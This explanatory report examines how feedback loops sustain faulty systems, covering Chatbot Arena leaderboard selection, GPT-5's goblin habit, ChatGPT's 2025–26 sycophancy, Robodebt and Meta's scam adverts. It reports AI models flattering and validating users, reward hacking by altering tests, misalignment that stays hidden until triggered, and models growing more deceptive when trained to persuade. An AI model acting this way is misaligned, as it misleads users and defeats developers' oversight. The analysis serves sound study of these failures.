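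CLAI tried adding a second AI agent to steer the system whenever it became too cautious. The agent overcorrected, and the swings between detecting everything and detecting nothing grew larger. Letting the process finish and then picking the best version from all the rounds worked much better. So selection, which can keep a fault in place, can also correct one if the team selects on a measure that counts missed cases.

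### Chatbot Arena

Public chatbot rankings bring many companies into the same selection process. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were using those scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

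*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million battles involving 243 models. It found that some companies tested many private versions and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site, and they disclosed this.

Picking the best of many scores is an example of regressional Goodhart. If 27 equally good versions each have a score with a typical error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, an 11-point lead means winning about 52% of battles. The response rejects a figure of over 100 points as the product of a simulation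 with an arbitrary spread of scores.

LMArena also pointed out that voting continues after a model's release, so the lucky part of its score fades. It promised to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. This is a good answer to the problem of luck, but new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from suiting the voters' tastes, because new voters are likely to have similar tastes. The error from the biased watch-time logs lasted for the same reason.

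Data could give some developers a more persistent advantage. LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. The developers of those models therefore receive more prompts and votes, which they can use to train models that do better on the site and so appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) had together received 29.7%.

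Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagreed about how much training on Arena data helps. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect. There is good evidence that high-ranked models receive more data, but neither side measured how much that data improves a company's place on the live ranking.

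Part of the dispute was about definitions. LMArena criticised a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

### Goblins in GPT-5

A feedback loop involving reward and reused data also affected ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive GPT-5 models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The increase did not look alarming at the time but became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

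OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, that reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

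The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but creature words became more common at nearly the same relative rate without that personality. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made the words more common in the model's output, some of that output became examples for later training, and that training made the words more common still. Engineers found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the training data for GPT-5.5.

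OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause, used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

GPT-5.5's habit is uncertain evidence of hysteresis. The model never had the Nerdy personality, but its training began before the repairs. OpenAI also did not report a test that removed only the reused examples, so its account doesn't show how much of the habit came from those examples and how much came directly from the reward.

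The habit was mostly harmless, and it was easy to investigate because engineers could search for the word "goblin". If the same reward had favoured a slightly overconfident tone, users might have noticed it much later, and filtering it out of the training data would have been harder.

### When reward hacking spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a coding model might alter the tests so that its faulty program passes. If developers keep the program as a training example because it passed, they teach the next model to do the same.

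Researchers also worry that a model that learns to cheat on one task will misbehave on others, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking in its production training had led to this effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom's team at the UK AI Security Institute looked for it outside a company's production training and also found some misalignment (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026), which suggests that the problem is not limited to Anthropic's training.

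Penalising the visible symptom can teach a model to hide it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

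## The case of flattery in ChatGPT, 2025–2026

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published an account of what went wrong, and journalists later interviewed many of its staff. We can use both sources to trace the flattery through training, testing, launch and repair, and ask at each stage whether it helped keep itself in place.

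### The April update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, using reward signals for such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves. OpenAI says the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

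Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 30% of the total reward, the candid answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. Now suppose a better memory lets the model tailor its praise to each user, which raises the flattering answer's thumbs score to 1.0. The flattering answer then wins by 0.72 to 0.71, and training pushes the model towards it. Neither change would have tipped the balance alone. (OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.)

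Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings create a feedback loop, because ChatGPT's answers affect the ratings and the ratings help train the next version. The loop reinforces flattery if users rate flattering answers higher than candid ones.

User feedback also entered through the launch decision. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, and by April 2025 the share of users who returned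 each day or week had become an important measure of success.

Flattery could therefore be rewarded twice, first in training and then when OpenAI chose between finished models. If OpenAI had removed only the thumbs signal from training, a model that flattered for some other reason could still have won the A/B test.

Both accounts agree that OpenAI launched the model despite some expert testers' doubts, but they differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI therefore either lacked a clear description of the fault, as its own account implies, or had one and gave the metrics more weight, as the employees' account implies.

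OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its launch checks, although its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the competing chatbot Claude, had developed such a test in 2022.

### A rollback to another flattering model

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told one user who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

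This was a balancing loop, since the flattery provoked the complaints that ended it. The complaints mattered mainly because they reached the company outside the measurements it had used to approve the launch, including A/B tests in which testers had liked HH. A milder version that annoyed fewer people might have stayed in place much longer.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that the version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, instead says that OpenAI went back to a version from November 2024.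 OpenAI's description, "the previous GPT-4o version", fits the Times account better.

At least one user had noticed the change even earlier. In Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it*, Ayrin said that her ChatGPT companion, Leo, became more sycophantic in January 2025. She said this made it less useful to her because it no longer told her when she was wrong. She stopped using it, so OpenAI could no longer learn from her ratings.

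If GG was already sycophantic, the signal added in April can't be the whole explanation. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, so user approval may have influenced earlier versions too. Neither account establishes how much of GG's flattery came from user approval.

In the same statement, OpenAI blamed the flattery on focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This may help with answers that please people at first and disappoint them later. It would not help if flattery also made people return, as it apparently did with HH. OpenAI also promised a more direct remedy, which was to treat personality and other behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

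GPT-4o remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused harm, or whether some of the people would have become ill without it.

Heavy users can account for a large share of the approval a company measures. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, but whatever the cause, their conversations count heavily. If 1% of users each send 50 times as many messages as any other user, they write about a third of all messages, and they supply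 about a third of the ratings if everyone rates the same fraction of replies.

### Users ask for GPT-4o back

In early August 2025, OpenAI published *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company said it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people left having done what they came to do. It said that using ChatGPT less could be a sign that the product had worked. It also said that it watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that they found the product useful.

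Return visits are a reasonable proxy for usefulness in many cases, since someone who gets a good answer about a lab result will probably come back with the next one. But the count also includes people who come back every night for reassurance, and on its own it doesn't separate the two groups.

Later that month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less, and many users objected that it was cold. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* that Altman announced GPT-4o's return just over 24 hours after OpenAI said it was withdrawing its older models. Paying users could then choose GPT-4o again.

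People had grown attached to GPT-4o, and their protests reversed its removal. This is the clearest example in this case of the old model's effects on users helping to keep it in service, although some users probably missed its writing style or familiar habits more than its flattery. Some people also preferred GPT-4o without having had months to grow attached to it. When Surge AI, which supplies human evaluations of AI models, had people compare the two models' answers, its evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o, even though the company characterised it as a "sycophantic friend".

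OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model began to use phrases such as "good question" more often, and that OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in flattery. That is possible, because a friendly model can still tell someone that a business plan won't work. But the result is reliable only if the tests could detect a small increase, and OpenAI had launched HH relying on tests that missed a large one.

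The pressure to increase usage continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to the company's Slack said he wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's aim was "healthy engagement".

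A target like this could lead managers to undo a correction if a more candid model lowers usage and they treat the drop as the problem to fix. But a faster or more accurate chatbot would also attract users, so the memo doesn't show that OpenAI went back to flattery to meet its target.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. That month, Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* described a trucking manager in Oklahoma who credited his ChatGPT companion with helping him to eat better, pay off debt and become a better partner to his girlfriend. His approval would look much the same in OpenAI's data as approval from a user who didn't realise the chatbot had harmed them.

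### Sycophancy in late 2026

OpenAI's figures show a large improvement. Gizmodo's *The End of Bullshit AI* reported the company's claim that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, puts the reduction at more than two-thirds. A fall from 14.5% to 6% is a reduction of about 59%, so the two claims can describe the same test only if the new rate was below about 4.8%.

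Outside researchers also found improvement. Digital Trends cites a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London in which a later model, GPT-5.2, was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it was less likely to reinforce users' possible delusions or make them overly reliant on it. These findings are stronger evidence than OpenAI's own scores because the researchers had no stake in the product and did not choose tests to suit it.

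Long conversations are harder to judge. OpenAI reported that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Even at a 1% failure rate, a conversation with 50 responses would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one failure if failures were independent. Real failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would be affected, but with more failures in each.

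ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so even a rare problem affected many people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates don't show how many of them ChatGPT had made worse.

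Most of these tests concern people in distress. Less dramatic flattery is common in advice about other people, where the evidence is less reassuring. In November 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had given its reporter. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) reports that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations sought life advice, and that nearly half of those, or roughly one conversation in 14 overall, concerned conflicts with other people.

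OpenAI's model behaviour team had found that the chatbot could inflame users' emotions and that it began its analysis before it had enough context. The team had also found that it gave firm answers to questions nobody could answer, such as whether a partner would love the user again. OpenAI told the Times that it had worked with mental health experts to build a test of how new versions handle difficult relationship questions. The document shows that the company was looking for the problem by then, but not whether the problem had grown or shrunk since GPT-4o.

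Anthropic published more detailed measurements of Claude. Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* describes an April 2026 study that started with a million conversations. Users asked for personal guidance in about 6% of those left after filtering. Главком's *Штучний інтелект втрутився в особисте життя мільйонів* reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

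Claude sometimes read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness, or called a user's partner manipulative after hearing only the user's side. Anthropic retrained its models to stay neutral, and in its internal tests Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships.

Anthropic separately studied 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 for signs that Claude was weakening people's own judgement. Serious cases were rare, occurring in between about one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the type of risk. Some users appeared to have sent, and then regretted, confrontational messages that Claude had drafted, though conversations alone can't confirm what happened afterwards.

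Claude has a similar fault, which suggests that OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was not the only possible cause. Anthropic had been measuring sycophancy for years, so testing for the fault does not seem to be enough to prevent it.

Comparing scores between models and years is also risky. *SycEval*, a public benchmark, tests whether a model gives in when its answers are disputed. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that *SycEval* scores change with details of the prompt, such as whether the objection names a particular answer and where the formatting instructions appear. These details can change which model looks more sycophantic. The models examined in the paper gave in at every strength of objection, so the fault is real even if its size is uncertain.

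A small trial in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* shows what the remaining behaviour can look like. The reporter claimed that social media had made people happier, and ChatGPT agreed with part of the claim. When the reporter claimed the opposite in a fresh conversation, ChatGPT replied, "Broadly, yes." Both answers then added plenty of qualifications. One person's trial can't show how often this happens, but a user could easily miss a shift this slight.

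OpenAI was still working to reduce ChatGPT's flattery in autumn 2026. Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT* relays a report by 404 Media that the company had hired hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and criticise the chatbot's replies. Their instructions were to make ChatGPT less agreeable and less inclined to present itself as human. Contractors who follow a written standard can give a low rating to an answer the user loved, so their ratings could weaken the feedback loop that runs through user approval. However, when a user describes a quarrel, the contractors still see only that user's side of it.

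### Lawsuits and the attorneys general

By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. One of the first came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. Digital Trends notes that press reports linking long conversations to deaths do not establish that the chatbot caused them.

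In a later case, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI after her death. According to Antena 3's *ChatGPT a sfătuit o tânără cu epilepsie să renunțe la medicamente*, they say she reduced her medication following a plan from ChatGPT, which told her not to worry too much as her symptoms got worse. In 2025 she had sent it an average of more than 1,500 messages a week, so by the usual measures of engagement she would have counted as a very satisfied user.

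The Tech Portal's *OpenAI faces scrutiny from 42 states over ChatGPT's impact on users* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman directly, alleging that the company had released its technology despite known risks. On 12 June a coalition of state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, and The Tech Portal says as many as 42 states may be involved. The Wall Street Journal's list of topics, quoted in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026), includes "user engagement and retention" and "model sycophancy".

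Legal action can work as a balancing loop that doesn't depend on current users' approval. Families can report harm to people who can no longer rate answers, and damages give a company a financial reason to correct a fault that its users enjoy. But legal action is slow, and the attorneys general sent their subpoena four months after GPT-4o went out of service.

### A loop that survived, or a fault that OpenAI fixed

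On one reading, the feedback loop continued after the first correction. OpenAI removed HH and restored a model that was also sycophantic. When it replaced that model, users got it restored, and within months a senior manager was asking for more daily users. More than a year later, the company's staff were still finding that ChatGPT made quarrels worse.

On the other hand, OpenAI found a serious fault in three days, withdrew the update that caused it in five, and more than halved the rate of sycophancy by August. It later retired the model that users had fought to keep, and outside tests also show that its successors are better. Few of the failures described in the policing or lending literature drew such a quick response.

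The second reading is right about HH. The first is closer for the milder flattery of GG, since that model or its relatives stayed in service for months after the company knew about the fault. But a fault can persist without feedback, and OpenAI kept GG for its gains in mathematics and coding, which had nothing to do with users liking praise. The return of GPT-4o in August is better evidence of a stabilised failure, because the model itself had caused users' attachment to it. By late 2026 the evidence points more to correction than to persistence, at least for conversations with people in crisis. For everyday advice about relationships, no published series of measurements settles the matter.

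OpenAI could settle much of it with data that it probably holds or could produce.

| Internal data | Result that would suggest a surviving loop | Result that would count against one |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on one unchanged sycophancy test for every version since 2024 | Sycophancy creeps back up between corrections | It peaks in spring 2025 and stays low after August |
| Two copies of a model, one trained on ratings of GPT-4o's answers and one on ratings of a more candid model's | The copy trained on GPT-4o's ratings flatters more | Both flatter equally |
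| Preferences of similar users with and without a history of using GPT-4o | Former GPT-4o users want more flattery | Both groups want the same |
| Launch decisions since the "Code Orange" memo | Managers chose versions that raised daily use despite worse sycophancy scores | They rejected such versions |

Researchers have begun to collect the first kind of data for open models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at every released checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Outsiders can't do this for ChatGPT because OpenAI does not publish its checkpoints.

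The second comparison would be the most informative about cause. If both copies flattered equally, training on users' approval might still cause ChatGPT to flatter, but the flattery of earlier versions would not be strengthening that effect. The flattery would then be an error that recurs because of people's lasting preferences. To remove it, OpenAI would have to change how much weight it gives users' approval, and waiting for users to forget GPT-4o would not help.

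## Why organisations keep systems that fail

Managers may know about a fault for years before they decide to repair or withdraw the system. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT was pressing for more daily users six months after the company withdrew an update because it flattered people. Researchers who study industrial accidents have tried to explain such choices, and several of their explanations also fit AI systems.

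### Gains that a team can claim

An organisation usually learns about a system's benefits sooner and more precisely than about its harms. Suppose a bank's operations team installs an automated fraud check that saves £2 million a year in staff time. The check also wrongly freezes 50,000 accounts, costing each affected customer £100 in late fees and lost time. Those customers lose £5 million in total, but only the £2 million saving appears in the team's results. Some customers complain to a call centre in another department, and others leave a year later without giving a reason.

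If the team withdrew the check, the team's results would get worse by £2 million. The bank will also soon have built the saving into its budget, so managers would have to cut something else. This is a strong reason to keep a bad system, but the failure is not yet stabilised, because the saving comes from the system as a whole rather than from its mistakes. The failure would be stabilised if the mistakes themselves looked like gains, for instance if the bank counted every frozen account as a prevented fraud.

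### Breaches that end safely

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Shuttles had returned from earlier flights with damaged seals, and because those flights ended safely, engineers and managers came to accept the damage as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the disaster, called this the normalisation of deviance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, recounts that a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. Because of pressure at NASA and its contractor, the launch went ahead despite those warnings.

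A run of safe outcomes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each breach of a safety rule has a 2% chance of causing an accident, a team has a 67% chance of getting through 20 breaches without one. The team may then conclude that the rule was too strict, but over 100 breaches the chance of at least one accident is 87%.

The mistake is even easier to make with software that causes harm slowly or out of sight. If a team skips its test of long conversations to meet a launch date and nobody complains that month, the chatbot may have done no harm, or the people it harmed may not have come forward. Either way, the next team can cite the launch as a precedent for skipping the test, which creates a reinforcing loop even if every manager acts in good faith.

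### Pressure from cost and workload

In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed a broader model in which an organisation's way of working is a point that moves within three limits. Beyond the first limit the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second its staff have more work than they can do, and beyond the third it has accidents. Managers push the point away from the first limit and staff push it away from the second, so it tends to drift towards the third. People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they often can't tell how close they are to an accident.

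For example, ten reviewers who each work eight hours can spend ten minutes on each of 480 suspicious adverts a day. If the number of adverts doubles and the company hires nobody, the reviewers have only five minutes for each. The standard of review will probably fall, even though nobody decided to lower it.

Kroll and colleagues describe similar pressure at Chernobyl. The plant delayed a safety test until late at night to keep supplying power to factories with end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The delay put the reactor in a hazardous condition that the late shift did not recognise.

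A feedback loop forms if managers see ten people getting through 960 adverts a day and conclude that the old staffing level was wasteful. Steady pressure alone is not a loop, and hiring more reviewers would relieve it.

### The price of admitting a fault

Suppose an insurer discovers that its software has wrongly rejected 10,000 claims worth £500 each. Admitting the fault now would cost it £5 million. After another year and another 10,000 wrong rejections, admitting it would cost £10 million, and managers would also have to explain the delay. Each wrong rejection therefore gives them more reason not to admit the fault, which keeps the failure in place. The incentive reverses if managers expect someone to find out anyway, because waiting then only increases what the insurer will have to pay.

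Staff may also change how they measure a problem so that they have less to admit. At Silicon Valley Bank, according to Kroll and colleagues, an internal stress test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, and the sale helped set off the run that destroyed the bank.

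### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme that demanded money back from people who had received welfare payments. Its central rule was simple arithmetic, with no machine-learning model to retrain, so the reasons it lasted must lie with people and institutions.

The Robodebt scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The system spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

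Averaging a year's income across its fortnights works only if the income is steady. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, averaging produces a debt of A$2,275 that she doesn't owe.

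The department then asked recipients to explain the mismatch. If the student no longer had payslips from several years earlier, or never saw the letter, the department could use the average as her income. The government had also counted the money it expected to recover as savings in its budget, so mistaken debts looked like successes, just as wrongly frozen accounts do to the bank that treats every freeze as a fraud prevented.

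Robodebt went ahead even though government lawyers had advised beforehand that averaging did not fit the law. Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, described this conflict as known from the start. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality. Another inquiry found in 2024 that a former head of the department had misrepresented legal advice and delayed telling the minister about the unlawful averaging.

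Some recipients challenged their debts at a tribunal and won. The department could accept such a ruling, cancel that person's debt and carry on averaging everyone else's income, the method that had produced the error. Outside watchdogs did not stop the scheme either. Holmes's report also criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to a law blog, barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

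The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it for almost three more years. In November 2019, it conceded in a court case that a debt based on averaging was invalid and announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. In 2020, the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to the published record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, or roughly A$4,000 each.

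The budget savings and the growing cost of repayment both gave officials reasons to continue Robodebt, and the scheme's false debts increased both. Normalisation of deviance explains its persistence less well, because the lawyers had identified the breach before the scheme started. The commission also found that some officials knew about the problem and hid it, so the scheme did not last only because officials misread the evidence.

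### Meta's scam advertising

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, runs a system that learns which adverts to show each user. According to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025, Meta's staff projected in late 2024 that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion (reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but he declined to give a corrected figure.

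The ad targeting created one feedback loop. The system is designed to match adverts to people's interests, so users who clicked on a scam were likely to see more scams. It would therefore count a click from someone who can't recognise a scam as a sign of interest.

Meta left many suspected scammers in place because it banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. A company that chooses this threshold in effect treats wrongly banning one advertiser as being as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone (95 divided by 5). If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 90 would be fraudsters, and Meta would ban none of them.

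Meta charged suspected scam advertisers more to win its advertising auctions. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that in tests of the change, scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly. The penalty therefore probably did some good, but Meta also earned more from each scam advert that still ran.

In the first half of 2025, Meta did not let the team that vetted suspicious advertisers take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. If scams and banned goods still brought in 10.1% of revenue, the limit was about 1.5% of the money from them. The team could have removed adverts worth more than that, since other advertisers would have bought some of the freed space. Stone said the figure was not a hard limit. Meta planned to cut the share of revenue from such adverts to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027, so its managers wanted a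 reduction, but a gradual one that would not upset their financial projections.

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers is better evidence of what a faster correction could do. These customers spent over $18 billion on advertising to people in other countries in 2024, and staff estimated that 19% of this money came from scams and other banned adverts. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then asked the team to pause and later disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Reuters linked the pause to an intervention by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Stone replied that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

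The rebound resembles the prediction that rose again after engineers reset a model but left its logs biased. Scammers would return whenever enforcement eased, so the rebound does not prove that Meta wanted the revenue. An exchange between staff in May 2025 is more direct evidence. One asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind many of the banned adverts, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

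The threat of liability was too weak to change this in most countries. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk. In Taiwan, regulators threatened to fine it $180,000 for each scam advert from an unverified advertiser. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit there, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam adverts fell by 96% after it tightened its rules. In its own tests, Meta found a smaller immediate fall, of up to 29%, in the places that required verification. It also found that its algorithms showed the blocked adverts more often in other countries.

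Meta cited a 58% fall in users' reports of scam adverts over 18 months as evidence of progress. That is encouraging, but reports are an indirect measure of scams, and users may stop sending them if nothing happens. In 2023, Meta staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

Meta also influenced a measure that regulators used. When Japanese officials searched its public advert library for scams, staff ran the searches the officials were likely to use and deleted the scams they found. Stone argued that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platform. The deletions did remove those adverts from the platform, but officials who run the same searches afterwards will underestimate how many scams remain.

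The security company Gen Digital examined 14.5 million adverts on Meta's platforms in the EU and Britain over 23 days and found that about 31% led to scams, phishing or malware, according to The Hacker News' *Meta Files Lawsuits Against Brazil, China, Vietnam Advertisers Over Celeb-Bait Scams* (2026). This is a share of adverts, so it can't be compared with the 10.1% share of revenue. Ten advertisers accounted for more than half of the scam adverts, which suggests that banning a few advertisers could greatly reduce scam adverts if the same people couldn't return under new names.

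Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reports that Meta wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026. Their share was 55% in 2024 and 70% in late 2025, so Meta is expanding a remedy that it had earlier decided to adopt only where the law required it.

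Meta sued several advertisers over scams in February 2026, and others have sued Meta. *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America filed a class action in April. In October, Rhode Island became the first American state to sue Meta over the scam adverts. The state wants Meta to pay penalties and give up its profits from the adverts, according to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*. Losing those profits would weaken Meta's financial reason to tolerate scams. Meta called the case "unfounded" and said it would fight it.

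### Competing for an audience

Competition can keep a fault in place if a company that corrects it loses customers to one that doesn't. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience would make them more deceptive. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

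A model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred. In the simpler training method, the model learned to write more like the majority's choice. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave. El and Zou trained the models on 1,024 examples per task, tested them on 1,024 new ones, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for faults. The table gives the share of messages with each fault before and after training with text feedback.

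| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
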